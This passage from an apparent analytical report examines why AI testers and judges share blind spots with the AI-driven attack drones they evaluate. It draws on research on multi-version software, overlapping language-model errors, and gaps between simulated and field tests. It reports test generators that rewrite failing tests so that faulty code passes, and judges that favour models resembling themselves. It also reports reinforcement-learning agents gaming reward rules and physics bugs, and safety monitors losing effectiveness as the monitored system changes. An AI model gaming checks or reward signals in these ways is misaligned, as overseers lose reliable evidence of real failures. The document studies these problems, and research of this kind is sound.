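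The formula assumes that within a given condition, such as smoke, the tester's misses don't depend on the details of the drone's failure. If the same patch of smoke in the same image causes both systems to err, their errors coincide even among smoky images, and the true rate is even higher than the formula gives.

### Two models from software engineering

The formula comes from research on software built in several versions. Some designers of aircraft and railway systems have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can still work correctly when another fails. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses.

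Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed why that calculation is usually too optimistic. They imagine a large population of programmers and define θ(x) as the share whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random, with no contact between them, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

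E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. For flight-control software, landing in wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. When one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the teams shared nothing except the problem.

Two versions of a program can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a single version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 0.003% of the time. In the paper's model, they fail together 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often.

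Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, so each team has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The variance then becomes a covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), which can be negative if the inputs hard for one method are easy for the other. Replacing θ_A with the weapon's failures and θ_B with the tester's misses gives the formula for undetected failures. Neither model was about weapons or AI testers, but the algebra holds for any two quantities that vary over the same conditions.

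Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults. They used data from a railway signalling experiment in which 27 students inspected code and 36 ran tests on two programs with eight planted faults each. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates was slightly positive (+0.0040) in one program and negative (−0.0381) in the other.

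With the two programs pooled, an average inspector missed 42.6% of the faults. If inspectors missed faults independently, two together would leave about 18% undetected, but the model's estimate is 24.4% because they tend to miss the same faults. Two testers would leave 30.6%. Pairing an inspector with a tester would leave only 18.9%, even though testers did worse than inspectors on average.

So negative covariance is possible in practice, at least for people checking small programs, but it would be risky to assume it for a weapon. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it between software versions in a real application, and insisted that developers measure how dependent the versions are.

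### Failures never generated and failures scored as passes

A tester can miss a failure in two ways, and m(x) combines them. If g(x) is the chance that the generator produces condition x, and d(x) the chance that the oracle flags a failure that occurs in it, then

m(x) = 1 − g(x)·d(x).

A miss rate of 0.8 in smoke could mean that the oracle is perfect but the generator produces smoke in only one test campaign out of five. It could also mean that every campaign includes smoke but the oracle recognises only one failure in five. In the first case there is usually no recording to review, but in the second a person can still find the missed failures by reviewing the recordings.

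Language models miss things in both of these ways when they write tests for ordinary software. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex functions. The tests nearly always included both values of a true-or-false input, but they included an empty input in only 38.8% of the cases where it mattered, a missing value in 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They also rarely checked the code that handles errors. A weapons test with similar gaps would include many scenarios in which the sensors work and the target is at the location given in the briefing.

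Once a test did run, its checks were mostly strong by Shi and colleagues' measure, which is whether they detect a change someone makes to the function's output. This doesn't show that the original output was right. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined the harder problem of detecting output that is already wrong. It gave language models inputs known to trigger faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, but their test suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Most of the faults therefore caused a failure during a test that still passed. The study kept only the most challenging faults, so the figure for typical ones is probably higher.

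### How blind spots come to be shared

A weapon and its tester will probably miss the same things more often than chance would predict, even if they have nothing in common, because some conditions are hard for everyone. Thick smoke, for example, hides a person from the drone's camera and also from anyone who reviews the video. Shared parts and shared sources can make these joint misses more common.

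One such part is the base model, a large pretrained model that different suppliers adapt to their own tasks. The drone's vision software and the AI judge might both be built on the same one. If that model represents a person lying under a blanket as baggage, the drone continues its attack, and the judge detects no civilian in the recording.

A language model can also write both the control software and its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used five language models to write short programs, kept those with faults that were hard to catch, and then generated tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference. This comparison measures the effect of seeing faulty code, which is not quite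 the same as the effect of using one model for both the code and the tests. It suggests that a test generator that reads the drone's source code may repeat the code's mistakes.

Shared training data can have a similar effect even when the systems share no model. If the drone and the generator both learned from footage of desert exercises, the drone may fail to recognise a vehicle under snow, and the generator will rarely propose one. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this overlap by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the smoke example, that ratio is 6.4. They trained simple models on credit and census records and found that models trained on the same records usually had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Individual error rates were nearly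 identical either way, so nobody could have detected the difference from accuracy figures alone.

If the developer and the tester use the same simulator, its errors affect both training and testing, as in the earlier example of badly rendered low sun. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, proved a related result for programs written separately by the same kind of process. If engineers debug two such programs on the same test suite, the programs will, on average, fail together more often than if each had its own suite of the same kind. Faults that the shared suite misses can remain in both programs.

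The requirements document is harder to avoid sharing. Suppose it defines a civilian as a person without a weapon, and the drone attacks a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves. A language model that drafts test scenarios from the same document may never include an armed shepherd, and an AI judge that applies the definition would score the attack as correct. Popov and Littlewood describe how software teams could all make the same mistake when the project's managers send them the same wrong answer to a question about the specification.

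But keeping the groups apart can also restrict useful communication. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner for this reason. It regarded communication between software and system engineers as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

A supplier that builds both the weapon and its test software may bring the same habits and code libraries to both. If its library for converting map coordinates is off by 40 metres in mountains, the drone will strike 40 metres from the target. A scoring program built on the same library will make the same error and record a hit. This can happen without any machine learning, because a simple distance formula is as vulnerable to the error as an AI judge.

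Finally, an AI judge may have learned the same definition of a correct target as the drone. Suppose the people who labelled the training images marked pickup trucks with pipes on the roof as rocket launchers. The drone attacks a plumber's truck, and a judge trained on the same labels watches the video and marks the target as correct. A judge trained on accurate labels would make the same mistake if it saw only the drone's list of detected objects, where the truck already appears as a launcher. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which tested AI judges on public datasets rather than weapons, found that a judge misses defects when it cannot see the evidence for them. Even a more capable judge would need a separate record of what was on the road.

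### When developers retrain on the test results

Developers will use the failures a tester finds to retrain the weapon. In the smoke example, the tester catches failures on 1.30% of missions and misses them on 1.65%. Suppose retraining removes 90% of the failures the tester catches and none of the others. The measured failure rate then falls by 90%, from 1.30% to 0.13%, but the true rate falls by only about 40%, from 2.95% to 1.78%.

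Retraining has improved the drone, but the tester now misses 93% of the remaining failures instead of 56%, so any earlier estimate of its miss rate is out of date. If the developers keep retraining, the measured failure rate can approach zero while the true rate stays near 1.65%.

This is a pessimistic case, because the tester catches a fifth of the failures in smoke, and retraining on those would probably fix some of the similar ones it missed. The calculation fits better when the generator never produces smoke, because the developers then have no examples to learn from.

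The closest measurement comes from simulated driving. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired a neural network that drove a car with a simple safety monitor that braked when it detected an imminent collision. They tested the same monitor with versions of the network saved at five stages of training. Between the second and fifth versions, in the easiest traffic, the network's own crash rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, but the share of those crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the crash rate of the car with its monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. If the monitor had stayed as effective as before, the rate would have fallen to 0.107.

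The driver had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. This happened even though the monitor used a different sensor and no machine learning, and the driver received no feedback from it. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would strengthen the effect. Their monitor acted during the drive instead of scoring it afterwards, and their car was crude enough to crash every few kilometres. They present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is.

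Engineers sometimes test two versions of a program by comparing their outputs and investigating only the disagreements. Popov and Littlewood consider the worst case, in which the versions give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. Testing then improves each version but not the pair as a whole, because the shared failures never show up as disagreements. A developer who retrains a drone whenever it disagrees with an AI judge could similarly leave in place the failures that the judge accepts.

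The judge also raises false alarms. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that automatically revising a system based on an imprecise judge can leave it worse than not revising it, and that the harm seems to grow as revision becomes more automated. For example, if the judge mistakes fence posts for people, a drone revised on its verdicts will learn to turn away from fence posts.

### How far does the argument hold?

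Systems built on the same base model do not always make the same errors. Bommasani and colleagues expected such systems to fail together more often, but in image recognition they found the opposite. Models trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs failed together more often than models adapted from CLIP, a large general-purpose vision model. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the photo collection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the study as support for the idea that shared components cause shared failures, but the study's results on base models were mixed.

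Models made by adding only a thin final layer to an unchanged CLIP failed together more than models made by retraining all of CLIP. If this carries over to weapons, a drone and a judge built separately on the same small set of military images could share more errors than two systems each made by thoroughly retraining a large general model. Checking only whether the systems in each pair have the same base model would then give the wrong answer about which pair shares more errors.

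A search algorithm may have very little in common with a vision network. Adaptive stress testing has not learned what a civilian looks like, and it searches for conditions that make the drone fail. Among the conditions it can reach, its miss rate is therefore likely to be lowest where the drone fails most often, which is the negative covariance that testers want. But if nobody put smoke on the list of conditions to vary, it will miss every failure that smoke causes (m = 1). The overall covariance then depends largely on whether the people who wrote that list overlooked the same things as the people who chose the training data.

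Human testers also have shared blind spots. Shi and colleagues note that tests written by people, too, concentrate on normal inputs. In a 1980s experiment, 27 separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, voting among three of those programs was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as using one. So a second opinion can still be well worth having, even though correlated errors make it less valuable.

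An armed force that replaced its human testers with an equally good AI model could still have more undetected failures, if the model's weaknesses were closer to the drone's. The gap in average quality between AI and human testers seems to have narrowed quickly. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that language models struggled with the harder faults and remained well behind human experts. A year later, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found that one model's tests were no weaker than tests written by people. But average quality corresponds to E[m], which was the same for the tester that was weak in smoke and the one that was weak in rain, so it doesn't show whether a tester shares the drone's weaknesses.

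Reusing one model may also reduce variety. Unlike ten human testers with different backgrounds, ten copies of one model start from the same training and may repeat much of each other's work. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the copies are not independent draws from a population. Different prompts and documents could restore some of the variety, but how much would need to be measured.

The covariance for a particular weapon is difficult to measure because it depends on failures that the tester missed, which an ordinary test campaign does not record. In the railway experiment, the researchers could calculate it because they had planted the faults and knew what each student had missed.

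## How much do AI errors overlap in experiments?

Researchers can measure how much errors overlap when they know the right answer to every case. They have done this for separately written programs, for language models that answer questions or judge other models, and for models that write software tests. None of these experiments paired a weapon with the AI that tested it, so their results apply to weapons only by analogy.

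### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes 27 programs that students wrote separately to solve the same problem, which came from an aerospace company. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

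Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used different cases for each program, so that the same test would not remove the same faults everywhere. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million cases. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail would be

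1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁),

where P₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input and P₁ the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. This comes to about 126. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But on two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them.

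Many of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. To check whether three echoes lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form. They are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these errors. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

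The result annoyed supporters of multi-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One objection was that classroom programs written without a strict method and tested on only 200 cases were bound to share faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also done their own testing, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The average in an earlier UCLA experiment was 27%, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its inputs may have been harder.

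The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. But counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. In the 1986 experiment, four programs had the same fault in how they compared angles, yet it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether its programs failed independently.

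The best evidence against the critics is a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published it as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, among the authors. Another critic, Michael Lyu, still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in a later paper, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Better development methods may well reduce the overlap, but the critics' experiments did not show that they remove it. All of these programs were small, and most or all of the programmers were students, so the factor of ten should not be applied to other software.

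In the follow-up most relevant to testers, Shimeall and Leveson compared ways of removing faults from eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson, who mention the study in their reply, suggest that the people who construct test data are prone to the same oversights as the programmers.

### The same problem given to coding agents

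Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, in 69 combinations. The 48 programs that passed the 200-case test were then run on a million random inputs.

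On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the failing programs had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

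Using different tools did not make identical failures much less common. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool. Identical failures also occurred between programs written in different programming languages.

Errors overlapped 3.7 times as often as independence would predict here, compared with ten times in 1986, but this does not show that agents' errors are more independent than students'. The ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the pool, and it was 155 among just the 13 programs written in Pascal. The specification has also been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

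Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes among every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can outvote it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a program with the common circle mistake. So voting removed the unusual failures but left many of the shared ones, which are the ones that matter when one AI system tests another.

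### How often do language models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The other collection, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with nine wrong options. The corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

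Random choice is a weak baseline because question writers include wrong options that look right, and even students who have never met might choose the same one. The study therefore shows that models make the same mistakes, but not how much of this comes from the questions and how much from the way the models were built.

Comparing pairs of models gives more information about why errors overlap. On HELM, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added another 8, and higher accuracy added about 5. Some of the overlap had no known cause. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9%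 of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models, grouped them by accuracy, and measured similarity only between models from different developers. Their measure has the form

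κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models each get 90% of questions right and err independently, both will be right on 81% of questions. A κ of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

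One complaint about this measure is that it also rises when two models give the same right answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers an alternative that counts only matching wrong answers. Its values are lower, but the two measures rank pairs of models in almost the same order, so the choice of measure affects the estimated size of the overlap more than the comparison between models.

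Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. They do not claim to know the cause. Most of the models they tested are now well behind the best ones. Several papers from 2026 have measured overlap on other tasks, some with newer models. They include *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, on forecasting, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, on rough numerical estimates, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied AI judges that choose the better of two replies.

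| Study | What the models did | Overlap of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three developers' models made 568 forecasts | Correlation of 0.77 (0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Small models estimated quantities | Correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases count for less |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Models answered multiple-choice questions on law | Same wrong option 87% of the time when wrong |
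| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged pairs of replies | Correlation of 0.56 |

The correlations measure whether models err on the same items, while the legal study's percentage measures whether their wrong answers match, so the rows cannot be ranked. But all four papers found considerable overlap, including between models from different developers.

The experiments also provide little evidence that a judge from another company is much more independent than one from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Among small models, errors were less correlated within a family than across families on one dataset, and more correlated on another. The study of numerical estimates found no clear effect of model family.

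### Different judges, and wrong answer keys

The lowest correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, 0.07, was between a leading judge and a much smaller one. This sounds ideal for a tester, but the small judge also makes many more mistakes. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and an error correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)].

The leading judges were wrong on 11% of pairs on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so two of them would both be wrong on about 5.5% of pairs. The small judges were wrong on 34% of pairs, and a leading judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. If a leading judge were the system under test, a second leading judge would miss half of its errors and a small judge would miss 43%. The large drop in correlation would therefore reduce missed errors only modestly, and the small judge would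 also raise far more false alarms.

Errors in the reference answers could also explain the high correlation between accurate judges, because when a reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the reference answers at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they used small judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time anyway. A few bad reference answers affect the results much more when a judge is wrong only 8% of the time.

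The trend towards more similar mistakes in better models could be partly an artefact of wrong reference answers. If three judges were each right 97% of the time and erred independently, but 5% of the reference answers were wrong, the judges would appear to be right 92% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.59. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 92%, with an error correlation of 0.56. This does not prove that the answer key was at fault. On a second dataset, the same three judges scored only 71% and had a correlation of 0.60, which would take a great many wrong reference answers to explain. Researchers could test this explanation by having experts recheck the questions that every strong model gets "wrong".

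### Do judges go easy on similar systems?

Kim and colleagues measured how much AI judges reward mistakes they share with the models they grade, by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It overrated some models from its own developer even more. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it could not credit correct answers it did not know.

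Goel and colleagues tested more realistic judges. Thirty-nine models answered questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

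Goel and colleagues found that, across all the models, judges gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves. Part of this is deserved, because a model similar to a good judge is usually good too. But the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after they controlled for accuracy. They point out that this does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

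This is a reason to distrust a drone's good score when the AI judge resembles the drone's own software. But the judges in the experiment graded answers from their own knowledge. A judge that has data on where the missile landed has better evidence, so how it classifies a vehicle may matter less.

### Tests that preserve a bug

A test generator can also repeat a system's mistakes because it treats the system's current behaviour as correct. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) examined whether tools such as CoverAgent and CoverUp find bugs or unintentionally approve faulty code. They concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that "design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs".

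Suppose a drone has a fault that makes it turn away from fence posts. A test that expects the drone to carry on will fail on the current software, and a programmer would ask whether the test or the software is wrong. According to Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, the AI tools are designed to treat the software as correct, so they rewrite or discard failing tests. In this example, they would keep a test that expects the drone to turn away. When an engineer later corrects the drone, that test fails, and the correction looks like a new fault.

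In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared tests that eleven models wrote from real faulty Java code with tests the same models wrote from the corrected versions, running every test on both versions of the code.

| Code the model saw | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected | 0.46% | 8.51% |

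Seeing the faulty code therefore made the models about eight times as likely to write a test that protects the bug, and about a third as likely to write one that finds it. This agrees with what Konstantinou and colleagues found on smaller programs. The models that found the most bugs when shown corrected code also tended to write the most tests that protected bugs when shown faulty code. A better model may be better at working out what the code does and writing that down as the requirement.

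Still, most of the tests neither detected the bug nor required the faulty behavior. Zhao and colleagues found that more than 90% of tests that pass on faulty code also pass on the corrected code, because they check something the bug does not affect. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues had counted every test that passes on faulty code as misled by it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when tests are written from faulty code, their coverage (the share of the code they run) is a poor predictor of whether they will detect the bug.

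Charoosaei and colleagues studied what happens to these tests over time. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects used in science and data analysis, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests protected the planted fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The tools normally discard tests that fail, including those that reveal a fault, but the researchers kept them to count them. After several later changes to the software, 83% to 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did.

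The faults were artificial and deliberately hard to detect, so the rates may differ for typical mistakes. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the software is for, so it would also apply to an AI that writes tests from a drone's control code. A search tool that looks for collisions would avoid the problem, because the definition of a collision does not come from the code.

### Do vision models fail on the same images?

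Target recognition is a vision task, so the experiment closest to weapons use would compare the errors two vision models make on the same images. Bommasani and colleagues compared image models, but on photographs of celebrities, which are very different from photographs of vehicles under camouflage netting.

Vision researchers usually measure overlap with error consistency, which Goel and colleagues extended. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance as their measure does. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that error consistency is a rescaled covariance, which connects it directly to the formula for undetected failures.

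Suppose testers have 1,000 labelled images. The drone's vision software gets 100 wrong and the AI judge gets 100 wrong, including 40 that the drone also got wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10. The two systems are both right or both wrong on 880 images, compared with 820 expected by chance, so error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The covariance of their errors is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The judge is right on 90% of all images but misses 40% of the drone's mistakes.

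People also make overlapping mistakes. When ten people took a visual grouping test in *More Accurate, Less Human*, error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. So replacing an AI judge with a person does not guarantee independent errors, and the choice of person could matter a lot.

Error consistency does not account for which wrong answer each observer gave. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a second measure, misclassification agreement, which measures whether observers give the same wrong label in cases they both get wrong. For example, if the drone and the judge both mistake a shepherd for a soldier, the judge will approve the attack. If the judge instead mistakes the shepherd for a fence post, it may still report that the drone attacked something that was not a soldier.

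### Applying the results to weapons

The 60% from HELM is the chance that two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It is not the chance that an AI tester will miss a weapon's failure. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. A tester would then give the same wrong answer on only 6% of the questions the other model gets wrong.

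Using an AI judge to check a drone's camera images is fairly similar to the experiments, because the judge and the drone answer the same question about the same picture. Even so, a single agreement score can mislead because it mixes missed failures with false alarms. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that pairs of judges with the same agreement score can have very different error correlations, and recommends measuring the correlation separately for good and bad cases.

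The comparison is much weaker for a scenario generator and a flight controller. The controller turns sensor readings into movements many times a second, while the generator writes descriptions of villages and weather. Because their outputs never address the same question, there is no rate at which they give the same wrong answer. The relevant risk is that the generator leaves out the conditions in which the controller fails. The language model that wrote scenarios for small civil drones produced many similar ones, but its developers did not check whether the drones would have crashed in the missing ones.

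## Do results from simulated tests hold in the field?

A test generator can only choose conditions that its simulator can reproduce. If the simulator has no smoke, even a perfect generator will never test a drone in smoke. Engineers use the term "simulation gap" for the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the field.

AI-generated tests nearly always run in simulation because the tools that generate them need so many runs. The search for near-collisions between airliners took 2,000 iterations per encounter, too many to fly with real aircraft. A simulator can also repeat a run exactly, restart immediately after a crash, and place simulated civilians in a warhead's path without endangering anyone.

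### Where the gap comes from

A simulated test can mislead because the sensor input is unrealistic or because the vehicle moves unrealistically. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, treats these as separate problems and warns that a car that seems robust in simulation may still fail on the road.

A simulator can misrepresent both what the attack drone's camera sees and how the drone flies. The simulated camera may produce clean images, while dirt and glare spoil images from a real one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in such weather. Dirt on a sensor can slowly degrade performance, and noise too faint for people to see can cause errors. The report is about military AI models, not simulators, but a simulator that leaves out these effects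 cannot reveal the weaknesses they expose. Cold also drains real batteries, and gusts between houses are hard to calculate, so a simulated drone may reach a target that the real one would miss.

In a war, the enemy also tries to make the drone fail. Jamming can disrupt its radio link or satellite navigation, and the effect depends on the enemy's equipment, its location and the terrain. A decoy that fools a camera in the field may be easy to recognise in simulation if the simulator's designer modelled it crudely. Civilians may run, freeze or come closer to film the drone. Enemy soldiers also learn from each attack, so a simulator that was accurate is out of date a month later if they have started hanging nets over their vehicles.

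Small differences can also add up during a run. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared tests of a small self-driving car in simulation and in reality. The neural networks' individual steering predictions were similar in both, but the car's path sometimes differed, probably because each steering command changes the next camera image. Testing a drone's target recognition on stored images is therefore not enough to predict how the drone will fly.

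### Failures that cannot happen

Programs that learn by trial and error are good at finding faults in simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. One early fault let the hiders run away forever. After the researchers fixed it, the seekers eventually learned to exploit a bug in the physics engine that let them "surf" on boxes to get past the hiders' forts.

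Those agents were players, but adaptive stress testing uses the same kind of learning to generate tests and rewards the program for causing failures. Suppose a simulator calculates positions at short intervals, so that a fast-moving person can pass through a thin wall between calculations. A generator rewarded for civilian deaths could learn to send people through the wall just before impact. It would then report a failure that cannot occur in a real village.

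*Mind the Gap!* compared simulated and real-world tests of networks that steer a car, using camera images altered to mislead them. Simulated images were much easier to corrupt than real ones, so attacks in simulation tended to overestimate the number of failures. Those failures also did not correlate with failures in the real world.

An engineer who replays the run will probably notice a person coming through a wall, so a false failure mainly wastes time, unless developers automatically retrain the drone on every reported failure.

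One way to filter out false failures is to run each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three and treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This would remove failures caused by simulator faults, such as people walking through walls, unless all three simulators had the same fault. But it could also remove real failures. If only one simulator models glare, a crash caused by glare will occur only in that simulator, and the filter will reject it.

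Some simulated tests give different results when engineers repeat them in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its driving tests were inconsistent and left them out of its dataset. At that rate, 30 to 150 of the drone's 3,000 runs would be unreliable. Leaving them out of a safety assessment would be risky, since some may be close to the boundary between success and failure, which testers most want to examine.

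A generator can also exploit its scoring rule, even when the simulator works correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a simulated person earned a reward for creating danger around a mobile robot. In one case the person learned to step close to the robot, collect the reward, and move out of range of its laser scanner so that the robot would start again. This produced a high score without a collision. The method was still useful overall, since one version caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 test set-ups. But a tester who looked only at the run without collisions might have concluded that the robot was safe.

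### Failures that no scenario contains

Variables missing from a simulation are more dangerous than false failures, because the weapon passes the test and there is no failure to replay. A civil accident in San Francisco in 2023 shows how this could happen. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, describes how a human driver struck a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The car detected her and braked but still hit her, and she fell underneath it, where it had no sensors that could detect her. It then moved towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

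If a simulator ends each run at the moment of collision, or cannot represent a person under the car, a generator could vary the pedestrian's speed, clothing and position a million times without producing a case in which the car drags the pedestrian. Cummings does not discuss Cruise's simulations, and it is not known whether they had missed this failure.

Leaving a variable out of a simulator distorts the failure rate in the same way as using a generator that never produces low sun, and the error can be very large if the missing condition is common. If a drone fails on 0.1% of missions without jamming and 40% with it, and the enemy jams 30% of missions, the field failure rate is about 12.1%, while a simulator without jamming would give an estimate of 0.1%.

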